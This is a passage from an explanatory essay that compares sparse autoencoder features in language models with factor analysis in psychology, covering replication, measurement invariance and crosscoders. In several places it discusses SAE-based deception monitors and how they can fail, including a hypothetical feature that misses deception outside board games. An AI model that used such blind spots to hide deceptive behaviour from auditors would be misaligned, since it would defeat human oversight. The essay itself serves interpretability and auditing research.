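Taken literally, that would mean even their smallest dictionary was too large. The novel features that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 make this unlikely. A better explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that a dictionary can be too large for common concepts and too small for rare ones at the same time. It may have spare features for punctuation and none for a rare chemical element. No single size would then suit both, and agreement might not peak at any size. Too little training may also contribute,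 since overlap rises with training time and a larger dictionary has less text per feature.

### Whether a correct number exists

One reason to think that a correct number of features exists is that a network is finite and has fixed weights. If its later layers use certain directions and not others, those directions can in principle be counted, whether or not an SAE finds them. The example of coloured shapes supports this view. That network has six features, but a larger SAE wrongly learns nine because training for sparsity favours this. When SAEs fail to settle on one set of features, the method could therefore be at fault.

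The opposing view is that the number depends on how much detail someone wants. MacCallum and colleagues acknowledge that no simple factor model fits a real population exactly. With a large enough sample, an analyst can always detect another small factor, and has to decide when the remaining misfit no longer matters. Paulo and Belrose similarly think of SAE features as categories that can be divided further. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned about relativity might want a feature for Einstein, while someone studying national stereotypes might prefer one for Germany.

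Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a correct set of features exists. Their results are strong evidence against expecting an SAE of any particular size to reveal one, but weaker evidence that no such set exists. The case for a correct number of features would be stronger if, beyond a certain size, larger SAEs stopped adding novel features and runs began to agree. Their GPT-2 SAEs had not clearly reached that point. The squared error fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, although the last doubling lowered it by only 0.07. For now, a researcher who finds no feature for a concept can conclude only that it is missing at the dictionary sizes she has tried.

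## Comparing features across populations and models

An auditor who has labelled the features of one model will want to reuse the labels on its next version, much as a psychologist may want to give a questionnaire written in one country to people in another. Psychologists can do this safely only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that it relates to the factor it measures in the same way in every group.

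### Levels of measurement invariance

The earlier examples used scores with a mean of zero, which hid one part of the factor model. For raw scores, the model is

y = τ + Fx + e

where τ lists the intercepts. A test's intercept is the score expected from a person who stands at zero on every factor.

Suppose children in two countries take the tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and puzzles. In country A, a child with ability x is expected to score 50 + 8x in vocabulary. The translator for country B chose rarer words, so a child there with ability x is expected to score 44 + 8x. Taking six points off everyone's vocabulary score doesn't change any correlation, so separate factor analyses will find the same factor in both countries, with a congruence of 1. But a researcher who compared average vocabulary scores would wrongly conclude that the children in country B were less able by three-quarters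 of a unit.

We could detect the mistake from the other tests. If the children in country B really were less able, they would also do worse in reading, arithmetic and puzzles, in proportion to each test's loading.

Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
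| Configural | which tests load on which factor | whether the same factors exist |
| Metric | the size of the loadings | how strongly a factor is related to other variables |
| Scalar | the intercepts | the groups' averages |

Researchers fit a model at each level and check how much the fit worsens from one level to the next. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study about saving water and energy, accepts the metric and scalar levels if none of three fit measures changes by more than 0.01. If only one test fails, as vocabulary does here, researchers can let its intercept differ between groups and compare the groups on the other tests.

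### The Big Five across cultures

Psychologists usually find five factors in English-language personality questionnaires, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. In 2005 Robert McCrae and colleagues reported on students in 50 cultures who had each described someone they knew well. The American pattern of loadings reappeared clearly in most cultures and was recognisable in all.

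Psychologists had already been arguing about how strict such a test should be. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which loadings are zero and check whether the resulting model fits the correlations. The Big Five model often failed this test. McCrae and colleagues replied in 1996 that most personality scales load a little on several factors, so a model that sets those small loadings to zero will fit badly even if the five factors are right. They proposed rotating each new sample's factors toward the American ones and measuring the congruence between the two. The five factors clearly replicated in Chinese and Japanese data under this method.

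Procrustes rotation creates some agreement by itself, as Guilford's critics showed. But this questionnaire has 30 scales and only five factors, so rotating random loadings toward a random target would give an average congruence of only about 0.35. Rotation alone can't explain coefficients above 0.85. Congruence ignores the overall size of the loadings, though, and the method doesn't involve intercepts. It can show that the same factors exist in two countries, which is the configural level, and that their loadings are roughly proportional, but it can't justify comparing the countries' averages. For instance, people may rate themselves against those around them, so a country where everyone works hard could have an ordinary average for conscientiousness.

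A translated questionnaire can also impose the structure of the original. Boele De Raad and colleagues (2010) avoided this by starting from each language's own words for personality traits. They compared 14 sets of factors from 12 languages, rotating one set toward the other in each of the 91 pairs. On average, three factors replicated (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness), but solutions with more factors did not.

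Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013) tested whether the Big Five personality factors appear among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. They gave a translated 44-question survey to 632 adults, most of whom had little or no schooling. Neither confirmatory factor analysis nor rotation toward the American loadings recovered the five factors, and two factors fit the answers better. The five factors also did not appear in a second sample, in which people rated their spouses, or among the Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school.

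The Tsimane may differ in how personality traits go together, or the questions may not work for them. When Gurven and colleagues dropped the reverse-scored questions, factors resembling De Raad's three appeared, but the fit was still poor. Those questions therefore seem to explain part of the failure to replicate. The result is also a reason for caution about the findings from 50 cultures, since students in different countries may have more in common than their countries do.

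### Features in separately trained networks

Researchers comparing two networks face the same choice. They can apply one network's SAE to the other, which is like translating a questionnaire, or train a separate SAE on each and match the features, as De Raad and colleagues did with languages. Unlike psychologists, whose groups consist of different people, they can run both networks on the same text and compare feature activations token by token, even though the neurons don't correspond.

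Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used this to separate several sources of disagreement. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M, a language model of similar size with a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, they searched the other set of SAEs for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

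| Pythia-160M features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same network | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia-160M trained with another seed | 0.73 |
| SAEs on Mamba-130M | 0.68 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.20 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same network lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Switching to another network lowers it by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.04. About 60% of the total drop therefore occurs without any change to the network. A researcher who compared only Pythia and Mamba might have attributed the whole drop to differences between the models.

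These correlations show that many features respond to the same text in both networks, which is roughly the configural level. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues also tested whether matched features have similar directions. They matched features by their activations, then removed pairs that responded to punctuation or padding, had no top word in common, or shared a feature with another pair. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then looked for linear maps that aligned the two sets of decoder vectors for these pairs and averaged the resulting correlations.

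The score was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. Flexible maps like these can produce agreement by themselves, but pairing the same features at random gave only 0.009. A stricter measure compared the distances between features within each model. Rotation preserves distances, so this score would be 1 if one set of vectors were a rotated copy of the other, but it was 0.195. The selected features therefore seem to share some directions, but only if the map may stretch them unevenly. This agreement is more than the configural level requires but falls short of equal loadings, and the comparison leaves out most of the dictionary.

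Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs from Pythia-70M with SAEs from a copy of the network with random weights. The similarity was very low, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. That 1% is less striking given that they trained these SAEs on relatively little text, and that only 2–4% of pairs survived even when SAEs of this quality came from trained networks. A better null baseline would compare two random networks, since both might reflect the text in similar ways.

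### One rotation between copies of Pythia-70M

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took the other approach and applied one network's SAE to another, using nine copies of Pythia-70M trained with different seeds. From the third layer on, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting their average would. McCann then aligned the second copy's activations with the first's using a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of copies at each layer. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

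The rotations looked random, as they should if the copies' neurons don't correspond. Their average distance from no rotation was 32.0, which equals the expected distance for a random rotation in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, √(2 × 512).

This randomness casts doubt on another of McCann's results. Without any rotation, decoder vectors from different copies matched with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the second copy's features were a randomly rotated version of the first's, the best match among 4,096 vectors should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The reported average is even higher than the 0.80 that Song and colleagues found for two SAEs on a single, somewhat larger Pythia network.

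Shared initial weights could explain the high cosines. The SAEs were trained on only 65,536 activations, so their vectors may have stayed close to where they started. If each vector had a cosine of 0.96 with a shared starting point, that would be enough to produce the reported match. McCann does not report whether the SAEs shared initial weights, so the match isn't evidence that they learned the same features.

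Other work makes independent agreement after so little training seem unlikely. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing time is limited, decoder similarity can stay within 1.5% of chance even though reconstruction appears to have converged. Training methods can also inflate decoder similarity. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, resetting inactive features raised it to 0.888 in a small network trained on arithmetic, but the increase disappeared with more training.

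The improvement after rotation doesn't depend on the matching figure, because it involves only one SAE at a time. But good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In McCann's smaller test network, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariances as the activations. A rotation might therefore restore reconstruction in Pythia largely by lining up the covariances.

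McCann ran a more informative comparison by applying the same SAE to two copies reading the same text and correlating each feature's activations. Before rotation, the average correlation was below 0.08 at every layer. After rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15–51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. So one rotation recovers part of the configural level, but many features still respond to different text. Because McCann subtracted each copy's average activation before fitting the rotation, the experiment doesn't test whether the intercepts agree.

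A rotation isn't enough to map between networks of different sizes, because they have different numbers of neurons. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead learned maps that can also stretch and shift the activations. According to McCann, they used SAEs from small models to initialize SAEs on larger ones, which saved a lot of computation. The transferred features are therefore useful for training, but they may still need new labels in the large model.

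### Before and after fine-tuning

Auditors will most often need to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, for example one trained further to hold conversations or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the neurons should keep much of their old role, though a long enough training run can still change them. McCann compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia-70M copy and found that the SAE failed to transfer until a rotation brought its explained variance back up to 73%. The size of that rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between each neuron's axis before and after. McCann warns in the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* that this was a single comparison. It also covered almost all of training, far more than most fine-tuning does.

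In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on a base model usually also works on the chat version, though the first Gemma 2B was an exception. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained separately on the base and chat versions of that model. They got a similarity score of 0.84 after linear alignment, and about half of the feature pairs remained after filtering. This suggests that many features can persist through fine-tuning even when the base model's SAE no longer captures them correctly.

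Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured the change on identical text. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, arithmetic, refusals and tool use, with at most 2,000 examples for each. He then passed the activations from before and after through the same public SAEs. After fine-tuning on logical inference, these were the average cosines for the largest SAEs:

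| Layer | Raw activations | SAE feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that the high similarity of the raw activations hides a much larger change in the features. But the raw cosines may be high for the same reason that two factors with all-positive loadings have high congruence. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that every token shares and that fine-tuning doesn't change. If the rest has a cosine of only 0.6 with its old version, the overall cosine is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. An SAE can absorb the shared component into its constant, so its features would mostly reflect the part that changed. Subtracting the average activation before comparing would show how much of the gap between activation similarity and feature similarity is due to the shared component.

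Chopra used explanations written for the original model to interpret the changed features. If a feature labelled "refusal" becomes more active, the model may be representing refusals more often, or the feature may now respond to something else. Using the old labels assumes configural invariance, which fine-tuning may have broken. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) makes a similar assumption. In that study, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics shifted mainly a small subset of features. If the other features keep their meaning, auditors could recheck only the ones that changed, as psychologists do when one test fails.

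Researchers would still need to find out which features keep their meaning after fine-tuning. The size of a shift in a feature's activation doesn't prove whether its meaning has changed. Better evidence of configural invariance would be that an explanation written for the original model predicts the feature's activity just as accurately in the fine-tuned model.

Researchers can also try to preserve features during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, a model that links images with text, with a penalty for adding or removing SAE features. After fine-tuning, the original SAE still explained 75% of the variance, and the overlap with the original features was 0.78, higher than with a standard penalty that ignores features. Some of that overlap follows directly from the penalty, so it can't show that fine-tuned models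 naturally keep their features. But the results suggest that developers could make a model easier to audit by constraining its fine-tuning.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes a single list of feature activations, then uses a separate decoder for each model:

base model: â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
chat model: â′ = b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

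In psychometric terms, a crosscoder assumes that each token has the same factor scores in both models but lets the loadings and intercepts differ. If dᵢ is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Researchers have interpreted such chat-only features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these features were artefacts when the crosscoder used the ordinary sparsity penalty. Their crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only features. The penalty on each feature is its activation times the combined length of its two decoder vectors:

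fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

This can wrongly make a shared concept look new, for example when both models represent it equally strongly. One shared feature with two vectors of length 1 then incurs a penalty of 2fᵢ. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature incurs the same penalty, fᵢ + fᵢ, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. In some cases, a base-only and a chat-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

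The penalty can also erase a weak vector. Suppose a concept's vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the concept's activation is 1, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.3. The penalty shortens each vector by up to λ/2, or 0.15. The chat vector shrinks to 0.85 and the base vector shrinks to zero, even though the base model has the concept.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fitted the base model's activations. Dividing this by the same multiple for the chat model gives about 0 for a truly new feature and about 1 for one equally present in both. They found that BatchTopK crosscoders largely avoided the errors, because BatchTopK doesn't penalise length directly and splitting a concept uses up two of the limited number of active features. The remaining chat-only features included ones for false information,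 personal questions and several kinds of refusal. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, also uses BatchTopK to avoid the same errors.

Comparing the lengths of decoder vectors tests metric invariance, but the lengths also depend on the overall scale of each model's activations. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, so even shared features tend to have longer vectors in the chat version. An auditor who ignored this might conclude that fine-tuning had strengthened every concept.

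None of these tests establishes scalar invariance, which auditors need to compare how active a feature is before and after fine-tuning. For example, suppose the encoder computes −0.2 for a deception feature on an ordinary sentence, so the feature is off. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, and this raises the encoder's result by 0.5, the feature will have a value of 0.3 on that sentence and be active on many similar ones. An auditor might report that the model had become more deceptive.

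The auditor could be right, because a constant push toward deception would look the same. In the vocabulary example, the other three tests could distinguish a lower ability from a harder translation. Here the added vector changes all the neurons together, much as a real increase in the feature would, so researchers may not be able to tell the two apart from the activations alone. They could subtract the added vector while the fine-tuned model is running and see whether it behaves less deceptively. If it doesn't, the rise in activation is probably a shift in the intercept.

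## Whether replication shows that a feature is real

Psychologists have been finding a general factor in mental tests for more than a century, and they still disagree about what it is. Part of the trouble is that "real" can stand for several claims. For an SAE feature, there are four:

- **It recurs.** Another training run produces a matching feature.
- **It reflects structure in the activations.** The SAE learned it from a pattern in the activations, and did not just inherit it from its starting weights.
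- **The network uses it.** Later layers compute with this direction.
- **It is a natural unit.** The network treats it as one thing, and other ways of dividing up the activations would describe the network less well.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two SAEs with frozen decoders and the same seed have identical dictionaries, although neither learned its directions from the activations. An SAE trained on a network with random weights may learn a feature for the word "terrible", which reflects a pattern in the activations but nothing the network has learned. If a network represents colours and shapes separately, removing a feature for blue squares will change its output, although the network does not represent blue squares as a unit.

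### The argument in both directions

To get from "it replicates" to "it is a natural unit", we need four premises:

1. The feature recurs in runs that started from different weights.
2. Chance and the training method don't explain the recurrence, so something in the activations must.
3. That something comes from what the network computes, and not only from the text it reads.
4. The network computes with this feature itself, and not with other directions that overlap with it.

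Retraining supports only the first premise. A null baseline can support the second and part of the third, but the fourth needs a different kind of evidence.

A feature found in one run but not in a second may still be one that the network uses, because even a well-trained SAE can miss features. Concluding that the feature is an artefact of the first run assumes that every well-trained SAE would find any feature the network used.

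Replication is evidence, though not proof, that the network uses a feature if used features recur across training runs more often than unused ones. Nobody knows these rates for a language model, but suppose, for illustration, that the network uses half of a sparse autoencoder's features, and that 80% of the used features recur but only 10% of the unused ones do. A feature that recurs then has an 89% chance of being used, and one that doesn't recur has an 18% chance. If 60% of the unused features also recurred, those chances would be 57% and 33%, and replication would be only weak evidence.

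### Thomson's bonds

General intelligence is a good test of the first argument because the argument's first premise is secure in this case. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues describe the positive correlations between mental tests as a robust finding that holds in many populations and doesn't depend on the exact task. Spearman explained these correlations by a single cause, which he thought of as mental energy.

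Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, began to challenge this explanation in 1916 with dice experiments. In his theory, the mind contains very many small causes, which he called bonds. They might be genes, pieces of information or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

Suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated bonds, and each has a value that varies across children with a variance of 1. The vocabulary test uses 6,400 of them, reading 4,900, arithmetic 3,600 and picture puzzles 2,500. A child's score on a test is the sum of her values on the bonds the test uses.

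Vocabulary uses 64% of all bonds, so it should also use about 64% of reading's 4,900, which is 3,136. The covariance of the two scores is the variance of the part they share, also 3,136. Therefore

correlation = 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

This is the same correlation as in the earlier example, where the two tests had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. The expected correlation between two tests is √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the bonds that they use. Each test therefore behaves as if it had a loading of √p, which gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the four tests. All six correlations match the one-factor model, so a factor analyst would find a general factor that fits perfectly. But this mind has no general cause. Only about 280 of the 10,000 bonds contribute to all four tests, and they are no more important than the rest.

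Thomson concluded that Spearman's factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Tredoux (2025), who takes Spearman's side, objects that Thomson's result depends less on chance than Thomson claimed. Tredoux argues that because any bond can help with any test, the bonds are already general ability divided into parts, and the shares p are simply factor loadings.

The algebra partly supports Tredoux. A child's total over all 10,000 bonds correlates at 0.8 with vocabulary and 0.7 with reading, and among children with the same total, the tests no longer correlate. So the total meets every requirement for a common factor. But it is a sum, and a sum need not act as a cause. Strengthening one bond raises the total, but it raises the vocabulary score only if the vocabulary test uses that bond. Spearman and Thomson could therefore agree on every child's factor score and still disagree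 about how an intervention would change the test scores.

There is also evidence against Thomson's theory. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should use few bonds. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while some closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general decline.

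### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake in which clean water, plants and fish all support one another. Some lakes would then be better than others on every measure, even though no single quality caused this. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make her memory more efficient.

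Their model borrows an equation from ecology. Each ability x grows over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that levels off at a limit Kᵢ, and aᵢ sets its speed. The second term is the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ sets how much ability j helps ability i. When growth stops, each ability has reached

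xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. Every M was 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When they set M to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they kept M at zero but made the limits correlate at 0.5, which is closer to Spearman's theory, the results looked almost the same as under mutualism.

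A general factor appears because every ability receives a share of nearly the same total. Two people can also reach the same total in different ways, one through exceptional memory and another through language. A search for the factor's biological basis might therefore find nothing specific.

| Explanation | Why the tests correlate | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | every test depends on it | raising the cause improves every test |
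| Bonds | tests share many small causes | strengthening a bond improves only the tests that use it |
| Mutualism | abilities help each other grow | raising one limit improves that ability most and the others a little |

In the simulated case, raising one ability's limit by 1 would raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19.

More replications can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict that the general factor will recur. Van der Maas and colleagues note that mutualism with equal values of M implies exactly the same correlations as a factor model with equal loadings. Other versions of mutualism, such as one where the abilities help each other in a circle, don't match any factor model, so correlations could sometimes rule mutualism in or out.

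Child development also provides some evidence, since test scores from the first three years of life are almost uncorrelated with scores at 18. Mutualism predicts this because the final abilities don't depend on where they started, whereas single-cause theories have rarely covered development. The support is modest, because psychologists had known about the finding for decades before anyone built the model.

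### Whether a factor must be a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the way psychologists use factor models is hard to reconcile with one possible defence of the general factor, that it is a useful summary and its cause doesn't matter. A latent variable is any unobserved variable that a model posits, such as a factor.

They start by noting that in factor analysis the scores depend on the factor, as in y = Fx + e. For example, being dominant leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. Socioeconomic status works the other way round. Researchers calculate it from income, education and neighbourhood, so a raise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. Thomson's total is like status in this respect. Choosing a factor model over a calculated index makes sense only if the scores depend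 on the factor.

Their second reason is that psychologists accept that they can be wrong about people. If John scores higher than Jane, a psychologist may conclude that John is more intelligent, and can use the model to calculate the probability that this is a mistake. The conclusion can be mistaken only if there is a true order of John's and Jane's intelligence.

The third reason is that calling a model true means more than saying it fits the data. A model with one latent variable can fit exactly as well as a model with two. If "true" only meant "fits the data", as someone who doesn't believe in factors might say, we could assume there was only one variable while estimating the correlation between two, which is a contradiction.

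Instrumentalists, who treat a factor as a tool for prediction, have replies to all this. They can choose a factor model because it predicts new scores better than an index does. They can take "Jane is really more intelligent" to mean that she would score higher on a much longer test. And they can avoid the puzzle about whether there is one variable or two by not asking which exists. Hood's *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* argues that choosing between models and estimating abilities both require at least minimal realism, while Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* argues that an empiricist can justify such choices too. Some psychologists are less patient with the debate. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a blog post, defends latent variables and complains about an article that compared them to the Easter Bunny.

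Borsboom and colleagues concede that they have shown realism to be the natural reading, but not the only possible one. Instrumentalism seems sound for predicting more scores of the same kind. It is much weaker for predicting the effects of a new teaching method, since the three explanations of the general factor imply the same scores but different effects.

The realism they defend is also limited. Differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is a force inside any one person. Their example is Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. An account of how he does it would mention perception, memory and a sudden insight, but would not include intelligence as a step. "A thousand clean replications" of the general factor would not change that, because they would all compare people with one another. In simulations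 they cite, one or two factors fitted a population very well even though most of its members had a different structure individually. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) responds to the philosopher Weinberger, who claims that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals.

The same gap exists for SAEs, although they compare tokens instead of people. A feature might describe how activations differ across a billion tokens without being a step in the model's computation on any one of them.

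### Features of the text and features of the network

An SAE feature is more like socioeconomic status than like a factor, because the encoder calculates it from the activation. Borsboom (2006) argues that the Big Five can't cause anyone's test scores if they are only principal components calculated from those scores. Likewise, an SAE feature can't have caused the activation it was calculated from. Only an underlying feature of the network could have done that, and the SAE feature is at best a good measurement of it.

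A forum post by StefanHex describes how an SAE could learn a feature that isn't the model's own. In its example, a language model has never seen Wikipedia, but an SAE is trained on the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, because the format is common and a feature for it reduces the reconstruction error. But nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format. SAEs trained from every seed could learn this feature, so replication wouldn't show that it isn't the model's own.

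In the post's second example, researchers train an SAE on a model playing the games Risk and Civilization, and find a feature for strategic deception. The model actually relies on a broader feature for power dynamics, and its deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. Someone who monitored the deception feature would miss deception outside the games. Both examples are hypothetical, but Heap and colleagues found easily explained features in networks with random weights, so the worry is reasonable.

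The post also proposes a test in which someone receives five real SAE features and five made-up ones, and has to tell them apart without using the dataset. This might be possible if a network treats its own directions differently from others, for instance by suppressing small disturbances to them, as some toy models do. Success would be evidence that SAE features belong to the network, and perhaps that they are natural units as well.

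### What interventions add

SAE researchers can remove a feature on a single token and run the network again. This gives direct evidence about whether the network uses the feature, which correlations can't settle. For factor analysts, studying how brain damage affected people's test scores was about the nearest equivalent.

For example, suppose two neurons have the same value on every text, and the network uses only the second. The first neuron predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Observing the neurons on more text can't show which one the network uses.

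In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking features on how strongly their activity is associated with it, then steer the model with the top-ranked ones. Guo and colleagues show that, in general, no such ranking determines even the direction of a feature's effect, because different networks could behave identically on all the observed text but respond differently to the same intervention.

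In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activation only a quarter as much, but raised the probability to 0.403. This example was chosen after the results were known, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

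The main experiments covered four models and up to eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line between each selected feature's activity and the probability of the right answer, which implies how much the probability should change when someone pushes on the feature. The actual effect of a small push, calculated from the network's gradients, was typically only 3–5% as large. (A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation.)

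Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time. Among the removals that had any effect, the gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the fitted line. The line did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active earlier, and they counted those predictions as wrong. These results suggest that correlations with the last token often miss what a feature does elsewhere in the prompt.

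Removing features chosen by their gradients also had larger effects on new prompts than removing features chosen by correlation, for every model and task compared. Correlations are still useful for finding candidates, and using gradients to check which ones matter takes little compute.

Gradients reliably predict a feature's effect only when the change is small. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest natural activation, the predictions were off by more than half for most features. Large pushes may also put the network in states that no text would produce, where its response is weak evidence of how it normally works. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature can affect an answer without being necessary or sufficient for it.

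Interventions are less useful for showing that a feature is a natural unit. Suppose a network uses the directions east and north separately, and a small push of length one changes the output by 2 if it points east and by 1 if it points north. A push of the same length to the north-east moves 0.71 in each direction, so it changes the output by 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.1, which is more than a push in either of the directions the network uses. Choosing features by the size of their effects could therefore favour mixtures, just as a rotated factor can predict school grades better than the original factors.

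The kind of effect can be more informative than its size. If east controls the topic of the text and north controls its language, pushing north-east will change both. Someone who expected the feature to change only the topic would see that something was wrong. But this works only if they predicted the effect precisely enough beforehand.

### Features that only one run finds

Treating features that fail to replicate as unreal would dismiss some that are easy to interpret. One SAE that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal text, such as disclaimers and licences. Its explanation separated active from inactive passages with 91% accuracy. The closest match in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. The explanation for that match scored 46%.

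The legal feature clearly follows a pattern in the text, so it isn't noise. The second run could have missed it for at least two reasons. It may have used its limited number of features on other patterns, or it may represent the same information with several features together. To tell these apart, a researcher could run the second SAE on legal text and check whether its reconstruction contains the first feature's decoder direction. Neither result would make the first feature an artefact. If the direction is there, the two runs have divided the same information differently, and if it is missing, the second SAE has failed to capture that information.

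The high score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature, since features of untrained networks can score well. A better test would be to remove the feature on legal text and measure how the model's predictions change. A large effect would support keeping the feature even if no other run found it.

Failure to replicate counts more heavily against the claim that a feature is a natural unit. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and only one has a feature for legal words, reconstruction gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. One might still match the network's computation better, but showing that would require other evidence.

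### The pragmatic view and the case for consistency

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the network uses. They see finding features as a search for useful ways to divide that space into categories. On this view, two runs that disagree can both be accurate, just as one map can divide a country by climate and another by language. Which division is better depends on the question.

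This fits much of the evidence, including how larger dictionaries split broad features into narrow ones. It also suits tasks where the result can be checked directly. A feature that reliably makes a model's answers more polite is useful whether or not it would appear in a run with another seed.

But disagreement between seeds is weaker support for the view than it may seem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the training loss, which has many local optima where a run can get stuck. That could happen even if the network had exactly one correct set of features. Nelson and colleagues used artificial data that did have one correct set, and ordinary TopK SAEs still disagreed. The results therefore show that SAEs don't produce a unique list of features, but not whether one exists. We can also call a feature useful without knowing whether it describes the network or only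 the text, and that difference would be crucial for the imagined deception monitor.

Song and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argued that agreement between runs should be an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If features change with every run, other researchers can't reproduce findings about them, and someone has to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. They add that agreement between runs makes a shared dictionary's explanations more credible, which matters most when the SAE was trained on private data that nobody else can check. The search for one correct set of features also can't succeed unless different runs find the same set. In the 2026 version, they ask only that researchers report agreement routinely.

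The argument about a correct set is strong, because two different lists can't both be the complete list of natural units. But it only makes agreement a necessary condition, and SAEs that learned the Wikipedia format in every run would meet it. Song and colleagues also say that unstable features severely compromise applications such as steering and unlearning, which seems too strong for a feature that someone has already found. Training new SAEs doesn't change that feature's direction, so researchers can save it and test what it does. Instability matters more when they have to find the feature again in another SAE or want to conclude from a feature's absence that the network lacks the concept.

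## Evidence that a safety audit should require

AI companies already use SAE features to examine models before release. An auditor who has found a feature in a single training run can justify some claims about it but not others.

### SAE features in audits so far

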